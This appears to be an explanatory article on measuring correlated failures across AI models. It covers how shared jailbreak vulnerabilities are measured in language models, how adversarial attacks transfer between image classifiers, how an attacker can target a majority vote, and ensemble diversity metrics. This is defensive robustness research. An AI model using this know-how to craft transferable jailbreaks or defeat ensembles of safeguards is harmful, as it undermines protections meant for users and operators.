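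Improving a model doesn't necessarily reduce joint failures. When one of the commercial systems improved from one year to the next, inputs that both other systems had got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected but, on average, only 10% of the errors it did correct.

Models can fail together more often than chance predicts even without a shared flaw, because some inputs are harder than others for every model. Suppose half the inputs are easy and half are hard, and two models each fail on 10% of the easy inputs and 90% of the hard ones, independently within each half. Each model fails on 50% of inputs overall, so chance predicts that both will fail on 25%, but both actually fail on 41%.

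Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for this, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for people. For example, they easily labelled a sample of faces whose expressions all three systems had misread. Their choice makes sense for someone who depends on the systems, since a joint failure does the same damage whatever its cause. It makes less sense for someone trying to find out whether two models share a specific weakness.

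The correlation of failures uses the same ingredients as the ratio, but with a fixed scale from −1 to 1:

*correlation = (share on which both fail − pq) / √( p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) )*

For A and B, the correlation is 0.29. It can reach 1 only if the two failure rates are equal. Suppose a strong model fails on 10% of attacks, a weak one fails on 50%, and every attack that breaks the strong model also breaks the weak one. The overlap is as large as possible, but the correlation is only 0.33. This matters for agents because the attacks that break a robust model are often roughly a subset of those that break weaker ones.

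Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a related measure called error consistency, which counts how often two models are both right or both wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree in this sense on 82% of inputs, while two that are right half the time will agree on only 50%. Error consistency therefore rescales the agreement:

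*score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

For A and B, the observed agreement is 60% and the expected agreement is 47%, so their score is 0.25. When two models have the same failure rate, this score equals the correlation between their failures.

Goel and colleagues object that error consistency counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses the same formula but counts only identical answers as agreement. It also accounts for each model's confidence. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another 51% and 49%, their top answers differ but their predictions are almost the same. CAPA calculates observed agreement by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. Goel and colleagues calculate expected agreement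 by assuming that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options.

We can calculate CAPA for A and B if we assume ten possible labels and treat each model as certain of its answer. Both models were right on 240 images and gave the same wrong label on 120, so they agreed on 40% of the images. The expected agreement is 23%, so CAPA is 0.22.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for chance. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. Multiple-choice errors can't show whether more capable models also fall for more of the same attacks.

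### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Bommasani et al., Toups et al. and Goel et al. designed their measures for ordinary errors, on inputs that nobody picked with a particular model in mind. Under attack, the same two models can look alike or different depending on where the attacks came from.

If an attack built on model A fools A on every input, both models fail whenever B fails. Chance predicts the same rate of joint failure, so the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 1, even if B is a copy of A. The correlation is undefined because A's result never varies. Among the MNIST networks, the CNN failed on 88% of images under its own attack, so the ratio between it and either of the other two can't exceed 1.13.

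Combining attacks from several source models can make models look more different than they are. Suppose half the attacks come from model A and half from model B, and each attack fools its source model 90% of the time and the other model 30% of the time. Each model then fails on 60% of inputs overall. If failures are independent within each half, both models fail on 27% of inputs, compared with the 36% expected if failures were independent overall. The mixture of attacks alone produces this ratio of 0.75, which could be misread as evidence that the models complement each other.

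Keeping only successful attacks has an even larger effect. Suppose two independent models each fail on 10% of attempts, so that at least one fails on 19%. If we discard the attempts that both models resist, each model's failure rate rises to 53%. Both models fail on 5% of the remaining attempts, compared with the 28% expected by chance, so the ratio falls from 1 to 0.19. Collections of successful attacks, such as those from the two prompt-injection competitions, have this problem. The Jaccard overlap doesn't change, because it never counts attempts that both models resist, but we need the failure rates from before the selection to calculate its chance level.

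CAPA has a further problem with targeted attacks. If the attacker steers both models towards the same wrong label, their errors are not spread evenly over the wrong options. The models may then agree because of the attacker's choice of label, even if they have little in common.

Researchers can avoid most of these distortions by running every attack on every model, keeping the failed attempts, and reporting results separately for each source model.

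### Models that differ only in their training run

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same jailbreaks work on two language models trained in the same way. They ran the same attacks on every model and sampled each model many times, since a language model's answers vary.

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection (pretraining), then learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (post-training). A number called the seed controls the random choices in both stages, such as the order of the training data. Chang and colleagues used 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and mixing the pretraining text), with three publicly released pretraining runs per recipe, each with a different seed. They post-trained each of these 75 models twice, using the same data in a different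 order, which gave them 150 models with 1 billion parameters each.

Chang and colleagues gave every model the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 responses to each. An automatic judge labeled the refusals. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that aren't refusals. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the two models' vulnerabilities across all the prompts.

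With only 20 responses per prompt, each vulnerability is a rough estimate, so even two identical models wouldn't have a correlation of 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this in three steps:

1. They split each model's responses into odd- and even-numbered ones, estimated the vulnerabilities from each half, and calculated the correlation *r* between the halves.
2. Each half contains only 10 responses, so *r* understates the reliability of all 20. The Spearman–Brown formula, *2r / (1 + r)*, adjusts for this. If the halves have a correlation of 0.90, the reliability is about 0.95.
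3. They divided the raw correlation between two models by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

The correction raised the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985 for one pair of models from the same pretraining run, and from 0.771 to 0.813 for a pair that shared only a data recipe. Chang and colleagues also checked the correction on twelve models they had post-trained twice, with the same seeds and nearly the same setup. The correlation between the old and new versions was 0.945 before correction and 0.9999 after.

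The average corrected correlations for the 150 models were:

| What the two models share | Correlation of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run (and so the data recipe) | 0.984 |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The order was the same for all 25 recipes. A new pretraining run clearly changes which prompts break a model, and new data adds very little further change. The data recipe matters more for how often a model breaks, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

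The seed explains little of the similarity. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the new models had an average correlation of only 0.844 with the original models and with each other. Tiny differences in the order of a graphics chip's calculations grow during training, so the same seed doesn't reproduce the same model.

These results suggest that a model pool gains hardly any diversity against jailbreaks from including two versions of one base model. However, the versions in this experiment differed only in the order of their post-training data, and versions from different companies would differ more. Separately pretrained models can also share weaknesses, for example because they learned from the same teacher model.

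### Why the best attack changes

Chang and colleagues also looked at which attack worked best on each model. Many of their prompts combined a harmful request with one of 91 attack templates. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just a data recipe.

Two models can have a correlation of 0.81 and still usually disagree about the best template, because the correlation covers all the prompts. Much of it comes from the large differences between prompts that nearly always work and prompts that rarely do, while the best template is often only slightly better than the next best. Suppose that five templates succeed 80%, 78%, 76%, 30% and 10% of the time on one model, and 76%, 77%, 80%, 25% and 15% of the time on another. The correlation is 0.99, yet the best template on the first model is third on the second.

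The 27% is also far above the roughly 1% expected if each model's best templates were random. An attacker doesn't need the very best prompt, though. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another. To keep luck from inflating the first model's measured vulnerability, they chose these prompts using half of its responses and measured its vulnerability on the other half. A model from a different pretraining run on the same data was only about 7% less vulnerable to them than the first model. Retraining may therefore change how attacks rank without giving much protection against the strong ones.

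Part of the 0.81 comes from templates that work well on most models and requests that most models tend to answer. Chang and colleagues removed these effects for the 1,212 prompts that combine the 91 templates with 300 requests. They estimated how much each template and each request raised each model's vulnerability, then subtracted both estimates. This left the effect of particular combinations, such as a template that works unusually well with one request.

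After this subtraction, the average correlation fell to 0.42 for models that shared only a data recipe and to 0.37 for models that shared neither, but was still about 0.95 for models from the same pretraining run. So mostly the same templates and requests work against separately trained models, but the exceptions overlap much less. The subtraction used each model's own template effects, so it also removed any differences between models in which templates work, and the 0.42 is therefore not a general measure of similarity with difficulty removed. The 0.81 is more relevant to an operator who expects an attacker to use strong templates.

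All these models had 1 billion parameters or fewer. Chang and colleagues found similar differences at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but only for one data recipe, and the figures may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger and get much more safety training. The judge also missed many refusals. It counted 53% of responses as non-refusals on average, while a check against human labels suggested about 28%. Models from the same run still had the higher correlation on 1,200 responses that two of the researchers labelled by hand (0.64 compared with 0.48, before any correction for noise).

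### What correlation does to a majority vote

Combining models by majority vote is meant to give the right answer even when a few of them fail. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves two limits on how often such a vote fails. (A Rashomon set is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one for a task.) Both theorems assume an odd number of models, *k*, each failing on at most a share *p* of attacked inputs, with *p* below one half.

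If the failures are independent, then

*chance that the vote fails ≤ ( 2√(p(1 − p)) )^k*

To see why, let *S* be the number of models that fail on an input. The vote fails when *S* is at least *k/2*, or equivalently, for any positive number *t*, when *e^(tS)* is at least *e^(tk/2)*. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average of *e^(tS)* divided by *e^(tk/2)*. Since the failures are independent, the average is a product of *k* factors, each no larger than *1 − p + pe^t*. The bound is lowest when *e^t = (1 − p)/p*, which gives the formula above and shows that the bound shrinks exponentially as the ensemble grows.

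The second theorem allows the failures of any two models to have a correlation of up to *ρ*. The average of *S* is at most *kp*, and its variance is at most *kp(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ]*. For the vote to fail, *S* must exceed its average by at least *k(½ − p)*. Cantelli's inequality limits the chance that a quantity exceeds its average by *a* or more to *variance / (variance + a²)*. Therefore

*chance that the vote fails ≤ V / ( V + k(½ − p)² ), where V = p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ]*

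For models that each fail on 20% of attacked inputs, the two theorems give these limits:

| Number of models | Independent failures | Correlation up to 0.1 | Correlation up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.6% | 24% | 39% |
| 101 | less than 1 in a billion | 16% | 35% |
| No limit | 0% | 15% | 35% |

If models fail independently, adding more of them soon makes the risk of a wrong vote negligible. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, going from 11 models to 101 barely changes the theorem's upper limit on that risk. Once the correlation exceeds about 0.14, the limit stays above a single member's 20% error rate however many models vote, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the vote does better than a single member.

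The true failure rate may be well below these limits, but we can't calculate by how much from the correlation alone. Consider two large pools in which every model fails on 20% of inputs and every pair has a correlation of 0.44. In the first, all models fail on the same 10% of inputs, and each fails independently on one in nine of the rest. The vote fails on about 10% of inputs, half as often as a single model. In the second, the models fail only within a certain 36% of inputs, where each fails independently 56% of the time. Most models are therefore wrong on each of those inputs, so the vote fails on nearly 36% of all inputs. The theorem's limit for both pools is 44%. Distinguishing them requires the number of models that fail on each input, which Toups and colleagues record but which can't be recovered from pairwise correlations.

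The formula should use the correlation between single responses when each member of an ensemble answers only once, as is usually the case. The 0.81 from the jailbreak experiment describes average behaviour over many responses. From the means and variances that Chang and colleagues report for one data recipe, we can estimate a correlation of about 0.38 between single responses from two models that share only that recipe. Even two identical models would reach only about 0.46, because the randomness in their answers makes some of their failures independent. The noise correction is right for judging how similar two models are, but it would make a vote among them look worse than it is.

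Neither theorem applies if the models fail more than half the time, and voting can then increase the failure rate. Under the attack built on the CNN, the three MNIST networks failed on 88%, 64% and 64% of images. If those failures were independent, a vote would fail on 82% of images, compared with 72% for a network picked at random.

### An attacker who aims at the vote

Both theorems assume a fixed method by which the attacker changes inputs. The values of *p* and *ρ* describe how the models respond to that method, so a different method can change both values.

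Suppose that an ensemble has three members and that any one change to an input fools each member 20% of the time, independently. The vote then fails 10% of the time. Now suppose an attacker prepares 20 different changes for each input, tests them on copies of the three models, and submits one that fools at least two. If the changes succeed or fail independently, such a change exists for 89% of inputs. Each change on its own satisfies the assumptions of the first theorem, but choosing the best of the 20 violates them because each member then fails on well over half of the submitted inputs.

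Hsu and colleagues give two reasons why attacking several models at once is difficult: it takes a lot of computing, and an input that fools many diverse models may not exist. They worked mainly with small decision trees, for which the first reason may hold. It is weaker for neural networks, where an attacker can combine the gradients of several models with little more computing than attacking them one by one would take. Whether a shared adversarial input exists depends on the models and the perturbation set, and a low correlation between failures under existing attacks doesn't rule one out. The models may fail on different inputs under every attack tried so far, while a perturbation that nobody has looked for could still fool them all.

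## Predicting shared failure from gradients and features

Researchers have also tried to predict which models will fail together by looking inside them, mostly by comparing their gradients.

### Why gradients indicate shared weaknesses

A model's loss is a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. If *g* is the gradient at input *x*, then for a small perturbation *δ*

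*loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ · g*

where *δ · g* means multiplying each pixel's change by its gradient value and adding up the results. Among perturbations of a given length, the one that points along the gradient raises the loss most.

Now suppose an attacker computes this perturbation on a source model and tries it on a target model. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, showed that the target's loss rises by a fixed fraction of what a direct attack would have achieved. That fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, *a* and *b*:

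*cosine similarity = a · b / (length of a × length of b)*

It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

For an image with two pixels, model A's gradient might be (4, 3), with length 5, and model B's (0.7, 2.4), with length 2.5. Their cosine similarity is 10 divided by 12.5, or 0.8. A perturbation of length 0.1 along A's gradient is (0.08, 0.06), which raises A's loss by 0.5 and B's by 0.2. The best direct attack on B of the same length would raise its loss by 0.25, so the transferred attack is 80% as effective.

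A third model, C, has the gradient (−3, 4), at right angles to A's, so the attack on A doesn't change C's loss. But an attacker with access to both models can choose a direction halfway between the two gradients, which raises each loss by about 0.35, or 71% of what a separate attack on that model would achieve. A cosine of zero therefore protects against an attack built on one model, but much less against a joint attack.

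The cosine rule is exact only when the limit applies to the length of the perturbation. The usual limit caps the change to each colour value, and the best small attack then changes every value by the full amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. A's and B's gradient values are all positive, so the best attack on A is also the best attack on B, although the cosine between their gradients is only 0.8.

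The cosine also doesn't measure the length of the gradients. If another model's gradient has a cosine of only 0.2 with A's but is ten times as long as B's, the attack on A would increase that model's loss more than B's. Demontis and colleagues therefore also consider the size of the target's gradients. Their third factor is how much the source model's loss changes when it is retrained on different data, since an attack that exploits a quirk of one training run is less likely to transfer.

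### Scoring a whole pool

For a pool of more than two models, someone has to combine the cosines of all the pairs. An average can hide two nearly identical models among several different ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, started instead from the highest cosine of any pair, known as the coherence. A maximum is awkward to minimise during training, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation, the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

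*GAL = log [ sum over all pairs of e^(cosine of the pair) ]*

A formula of this kind stays close to the largest value when the values are far apart. Cosines all lie between −1 and 1, so they can't be far apart, and in practice GAL behaves more like an average than a maximum.

Adam and Speciel proposed a measure of the whole pool, the gradient diversity rating (GDR). It is the share of all possible directions in which a small change would hurt every model at once, averaged over the test inputs. For two models whose gradients are at an angle *θ*, the share for one input is

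*(180° − θ) / 360°*

This gives 50% for identical gradients, 25% for gradients at right angles and 0% for opposite ones. For three models the share is *1/2 − (sum of the three pairwise angles) / 720°*, so it too depends only on the average angle between pairs. The calculation becomes hard for larger pools, but testing many random directions gives an estimate.

The measures give the following scores for four pools of three models at a single input:

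| Cosines of the three pairs | Average | Worst pair | GAL | GDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.50 | 21% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.50 | 22% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 12.5% |
| −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0% |

The first pool has nearly the same GAL and GDR as the second, even though two of its models are almost interchangeable. Only the score for the worst pair shows the problem. GAL also rises with the number of pairs (five models with gradients at right angles score 2.30), so it can't be used to compare pools of different sizes.

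The last row shows the most diverse arrangement possible for three models. Their gradients then predict that no small change can hurt all three at once. In larger pools the gradients can't point away from each other as strongly, so the lowest cosine that every pair can share rises towards zero. Adam and Speciel point out that separately trained models tend to have gradients at roughly right angles anyway, so pushing pairwise cosines down achieves less as the pool grows.

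A low GDR can also be misleading, because GDR measures how rare the shared harmful directions are and not how much damage the worst one does. Ten models with gradients at right angles have a GDR of only 0.1%, but an attacker doesn't choose directions at random. If the gradients are equally long, the best joint direction still raises each model's loss by 32% of what a direct attack on that model would.

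Adam and Speciel give two more cases where GDR is misleading. Three copies of one well-defended model score 50%, much worse than the 12.5% expected of three ordinary models, yet the copies may well be harder to fool. A pool in which every model gives its own fixed answer, different from the others', scores a perfect 0% because all the gradients are zero. Adam and Speciel recommend reading GDR alongside the robustness of the individual models.

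Researchers also disagree about how to treat negative cosines. *Diversity Training* counts −1 as ideal. *TRS* (2021), a method for training ensembles, uses the absolute value, and *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that passes inputs through several filters, uses the square, so both treat −0.9 and 0.9 as equally similar. *TRS* argues that training towards −1 makes models contradict each other rather than differ usefully. The sign matters for predicting transfer, however, because a small step that hurts one model would help a model with the opposite gradient.

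Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *EI-MTD*, added coherence to the training of a randomised ensemble of small models for cameras and similar devices. They did this so that an attacker who doesn't know which model will handle a query would struggle to find a good substitute for that model.

### Bounds on transfer

The cosine describes only very small perturbations. *TRS* gives bounds on transfer for perturbations of any length up to *ε* if the models are smooth. A model is *β*-smooth if moving the input by a distance *d* never changes its loss gradient by more than *βd*. A lower *β* means a smoother model, and *β* is zero if the gradient is the same everywhere.

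The main theorems are about targeted attacks. An attack transfers if both models get the original input right and both give the attacker's chosen label to the altered one. If *S_min* is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input, the lower bound has the form

*chance of transfer ≥ C − k√(1 − S_min)*

where *C* and *k* depend on the error rates of the two models, the strength of the attack and the smoothness. More similar gradients therefore guarantee more transfer, and the guarantee weakens as the models become less smooth. The bound is more useful for showing this relationship than for producing numbers. From the definitions in *TRS*, *C* can't be above zero when the two models are identical, so the bound doesn't guarantee any transfer even between a model and its copy.

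The upper bound also requires that no gradient is longer than some limit *G*:

*chance of transfer ≤ (L₁ + L₂) / ( M − εG[1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)] − βε² )*

*L₁* and *L₂* are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, and *M* is the lowest loss that either model has for the attacker's label before the attack. *S_max* is the highest cosine between the models' gradients at any input. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. It appears because every direction is at least half that angle away from one of the gradients, which is also why the joint attack on A and C reached 71%.

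The bound applies only if the denominator is positive. With illustrative values of 0.05 for each average loss, *M* = 5, *G* = 10 and *ε* = 0.2, it gives these limits:

| Highest cosine | β = 1 | β = 30 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 10% | no limit | no limit |
| 0 (right angles) | 6% | 26% | no limit |

Few attacks can transfer between very smooth models, even when their gradients are identical, because neither model is easy to fool. Gradients at right angles do not guarantee low transfer between the least smooth models in the table.

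*TRS* explains this with a picture of two decision boundaries that run very close together even though the models' gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. This can happen if one boundary zigzags steeply around the other. An attack that crosses the smooth boundary will soon cross the jagged one too, regardless of the gradients at the starting point.

The upper bound is hard to apply to a real network because *S_max*, *M* and *β* are extremes over all possible inputs. A low average cosine on a few hundred test images doesn't rule out a high cosine on other inputs.

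An experiment in *TRS* shows how much smoothness matters. One ensemble was trained to have low cosines between its members, and another to have low cosines and also short gradients throughout the neighbourhood of each training image. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 images gave these results:

| Robust accuracy | One-step attack, ε = 0.02 | 50-step attack, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Low cosines only | 56.1% | 0.0% |
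| Low cosines and smoothness | 44.2% | 50.5% |

The first ensemble looks better under the one-step attack, but it got every image wrong under the 50-step attack, which could change each pixel by only half as much. Some of the second ensemble's advantage probably comes from its members being harder to fool individually, rather than from attacks transferring less between them. Smoothing can also make models more alike.

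### Comparing features instead of gradients

Image classifiers often rely on patterns that people don't notice and that a small perturbation can change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, measure whether two models rely on the same patterns of this kind:

1. They take two unrelated images, say a dog and a ship.
2. They alter the ship slightly until one of the first model's internal layers responds as it does to the dog. The image still looks like a ship, but the first model should now see a dog.
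3. They show the altered ship to the second model and record its loss for the label "dog".

If the second model also classifies the image as a dog, its loss is low, so the two models probably share a weakness. A high loss suggests that they rely on different features. Yang and colleagues repeat the test with the models swapped, average the loss over many images and layers, and then average over all pairs in the pool. This final average can hide one very similar pair.

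The altered ship is an adversarial input, so this test comes close to measuring targeted transfer directly. It is therefore a more credible predictor than the angle between gradients at a single point, but it is slower because each image takes several steps to build. The test requires only probabilities from the second model, not gradients.

Yang and colleagues also trained ensembles to score well on a closely related objective. They tested three small networks with a 50-step attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that all three classified correctly before the attack. Only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another. In an ensemble trained with GAL, more than 80% of attacks transferred between two of the three members. We might expect this from a measure that behaves like an average, although it doesn't prove that averaging was the cause. With ADP, a method that diversifies the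 members' outputs, 60–70% of attacks transferred.

These results date from 2020 and concern transfer between members, so they are weak evidence of robustness to a joint attack. When *TRS* tested a DVERGE ensemble with a 50-step white-box attack on all its members together, robust accuracy was 37.1% at *ε* = 0.01 and 10.5% at *ε* = 0.02. Yang and colleagues, who introduced DVERGE, had already found that white-box robustness stayed low, and explained that their method spreads weaknesses across the members without removing them.

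Another approach compares only the models' outputs. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define diversity as the variance of different models' scores for the right answer on the same adversarial input. They use it to help an attacker choose source models, and argue that attacks transfer better when these models are both easy to fool and diverse. They tested their theory in experiments with 54 models. Diversity among an attacker's source models is therefore a disadvantage for the defender of an unknown target, even though diversity within the defender's own pool is desirable.

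### Where gradients mislead

A gradient describes a model's behaviour only very close to one input. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) compares models' gradients on an image with their gradients on slightly altered versions of it. The average cosine similarity was 0.98–1.00 for robust models, but 0.64 for ResNet50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

Such fluctuations also make it harder to interpret a cosine between two models. Suppose two classifiers have the same underlying gradient, but each adds its own noise, enough to reduce the cosine between its own neighbouring gradients to 0.64. The cosine between the two classifiers would also be about 0.64, although they share their main weakness. A measured cosine of 0.3 therefore understates how similar the underlying gradients are, much as a transfer rate understates shared weakness when attacks often fail on the model they were built for.

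Many-step attacks make the problem worse because they recompute the gradient after every step. The cosine at the original image describes only the first step, and the attack may end at a point where the gradients are very different. This matters less for smooth models.

Gradient masking can make models look diverse when they aren't. If a model's output is almost flat around each input and then changes abruptly, its gradient at the input is tiny and may point in an almost arbitrary direction. The gradients of two such models can have a cosine near zero even if the models' outputs change abruptly in the same places. This kind of masking has made several published defences look stronger than they were. Kariyappa and Qureshi had a related problem with ReLU, a common component that outputs zero for every negative value. ReLU left many zeros in the gradients, which made it hard to train with GAL,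 so they switched to a version that always has some slope.

Some defences have no usable gradient. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, give the example of JPEG compression, which can remove small perturbations before an image reaches the classifier. Defences that add random noise have gradients, but they vary from run to run. Wang and colleagues also object that the cosine counts every pixel, including the many that robust models largely ignore.

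They instead use a map that marks each colour value of each pixel as sensitive or insensitive. For ordinary networks, they still compute the map from the gradient, but keep only the sign wherever the gradient is large enough. For defences that clean up the image first, they add small random changes to the input and record which parts of the cleaned image still respond. They then take the cosine between two models' maps.

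These gradient measures don't work on closed commercial models, because outsiders can't compute the gradients. They are also harder to use on text, even when the model is open. A word can't change by a tiny amount, so the gradient describes small shifts in the numbers that represent the word, and most of those shifts don't produce the numbers for another word.

### Tests against measured transfer

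The clearest evidence that the cosine similarity between gradients predicts transfer comes from simple models. Demontis and colleagues tested several types of classifier, including linear models and small neural networks, on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. Attacks transferred better when the source model's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's, as the theory predicts. Simple, strongly regularised models also tended to be better sources, because their loss varied less from one training set to another.

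Adam and Speciel tested GDR on ensembles of three small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They trained some ensembles with a penalty on similar gradients and some without, then swapped members between them to create more combinations. Attacks tended to fool all three members in the same way less often when an ensemble had a lower GDR. But the strongest of the three attacks often succeeded regardless of GDR when it could make large changes to the images. Two of the attacks were tested on only 500 images, so their results are noisy.

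GAL also did well in its original tests. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested ensembles of five networks against attacks built on a separate ensemble. For ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, training with GAL raised accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks from 8.6% to 50.0%. When the attacks could change each pixel three times as much, GAL raised it only from 3.2% to 11.7%. These attacks came from outside the ensemble, so the results don't directly contradict the high transfer that Yang and colleagues later found between members.

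Training models to reduce the cosine can lower it at the training images without removing the shared weakness, as the 50-step attack on the low-cosine ensemble in *TRS* suggests. A measure that predicts transfer well among ordinary models may therefore stop doing so once people optimise for it.

A recent test on unusual models gave an ambiguous answer. *FlyHack* (2026) compares 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system, based on a map of its neurons, with six convolutional networks. The fly models had the more similar gradients, with an average cosine of 0.14, compared with −0.08 for convolutional networks of the same size. Whether they also had more transfer depended on how the experimenters set the size of the perturbations:

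| Limit on the perturbation | Transfer between fly models | Transfer between convolutional networks of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every source model | 61% | 50% |
| Scaled to each source model | 15% | 29% |

The cosine predicts the right order when every model has the same perturbation limit, but the wrong order when the limits are scaled. The figures for the convolutional networks come from only 24 attacks, so chance could explain much of the difference. Still, the cosine doesn't depend on the perturbation's size, so it can't predict the order in both rows.

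Wang and colleagues found that the sensitivity maps of four adversarially trained image classifiers concentrated on the same parts of the image, even though the networks had different designs. The maps of ordinary networks were noisy and agreed much less. With changes of up to 4 steps out of 255, simple attacks built on one adversarially trained network fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average, while the same type of attack built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks 2.8% of the time.

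Both rates are low, but robust networks are hard to fool even directly. Attacks built on each of the four robust networks fooled that network only 14–42% of the time, while direct attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 always succeeded. Dividing each transfer rate by the target's direct rate gives an average of about 18% for the robust networks. This supports the suspicion that raw transfer rates make adversarially trained models look more diverse than they are.

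Architecture was a poor predictor of shared failure by comparison. An ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one share an architecture, but only 0.4% of attacks on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one, and 5.6% of attacks on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one.

Another possible predictor is the similarity between models' internal representations, the numbers their layers compute for an input. Klause and Bunzel compared many convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Complex networks such as DenseNet had lower CKA scores, yet complex networks were also more vulnerable to some transferred attacks. A low CKA score therefore does not reliably indicate protection.

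*AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred attacks on language models, applies CKA and other measures to 20 models' representations of harmful prompts. One measure compares how far each model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Two models could score as similar on this measure while using different features to tell the prompts apart, so an attack that disguises the features one model uses might leave the other's intact.

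## Differential immunity, or how unevenly one attack hits a group

Differential immunity measures how much an attack's success rate varies between the members of a pool. Calculating it takes only the outcome table, so it works for closed models as long as someone can run the attacks on them.

The idea comes from computer security. If a system never changes, an attacker can study it for as long as they like before attacking. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) explains that a moving target defence removes this advantage by continually switching the system between configurations. An attack prepared for one configuration may then run against a different one.

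Switching helps only if the configurations have different weaknesses. *The What, When, and How of Strategic Movement in Adversarial Settings* (Sengupta, 2020), a thesis on such defences, separates three decisions: which configurations to use, when to switch, and how to choose the next one. Differential immunity helps with the first. In *MTDeep*, the configurations are the members of a randomised ensemble.

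### The formula

Sengupta and colleagues start from the success rate of each attack on each network, in per cent. They give every attack a score, and the pool gets the lowest of these scores:

*score of an attack = (highest rate − lowest rate + 1) / (highest rate + 1)*

*differential immunity = lowest score of any attack*

The difference in the numerator is the gap between the most and least affected networks. A wide gap means the attack works much better on some networks than on others, so switching can help.

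Dividing by the highest rate gives the same gap a lower score when the attack is strong. An attack with rates of 30% and 10% scores 21/31, or 0.68, while one with rates of 90% and 70% scores 21/91, or 0.23.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an attack never works. Without the 1 in the numerator, any attack that fools every network at the same rate would score zero. With it, an attack that fools every network 10% of the time scores 0.09, and one that fools every network 90% of the time scores 0.01.

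The last step takes the minimum because the attacker chooses the attack. Sengupta and colleagues describe the result as a measure of an ensemble's worst-case transferability. It ranges from almost 0, when some attack hits every network about equally hard, to 1.

A little algebra makes the formula easier to read:

*score of an attack = 1 − lowest rate / (highest rate + 1)*

An attack scores about 0.5 if it fools the least affected network about half as often as the most affected one. The rates at which it fools the other networks don't change the score.

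The table of attacks on three MNIST networks gives these scores:

| Attack built on | Highest rate | Lowest rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.37% (CNN) | 63.63% (MLP) | 0.29 |
| MLP | 98.04% (MLP) | 52.46% (CNN) | 0.47 |
| HRNN | 90.35% (HRNN) | 25.35% (CNN) | 0.72 |

The pool's differential immunity is 0.29, whereas the mean of the three scores is 0.49. Sengupta and colleagues found the low value interesting because the three networks have such different designs.

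The minimum comes from the most even attack, which isn't always the most damaging one. If the system uses each network equally often, the attack built on the CNN causes errors on 72% of images and the attack built on the MLP causes errors on 75%. An attacker would therefore prefer the MLP attack, even though the CNN attack determines the score.

### The ImageNet score

Sengupta and colleagues also scored six ImageNet classifiers and reported a differential immunity of 0.34, but that value doesn't match their table. The lowest score calculated from the table is 0.40, for the attack built on GoogLeNet, whose rates range from 47.7% to 78.9%.

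The table also has its row and column labels swapped. Sengupta and colleagues copied the figures from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), where each row is an attack and each column is a network, but they labelled the rows as networks and the columns as attacks. Each attack is a single pattern, computed for one network, that fools that network on most images and changes each colour value by at most 10 steps out of 255.

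The mix-up matters because transfer isn't symmetrical. With the original labels, the attack built on VGG-16 has the lowest score, 0.30. It fools VGG-16 on 78.3% of images, the closely related VGG-19 on 73.1%, and CaffeNet, the least affected network, on 55.8%. The attack built on VGG-19 affects the networks almost as evenly, with a score of 0.32.

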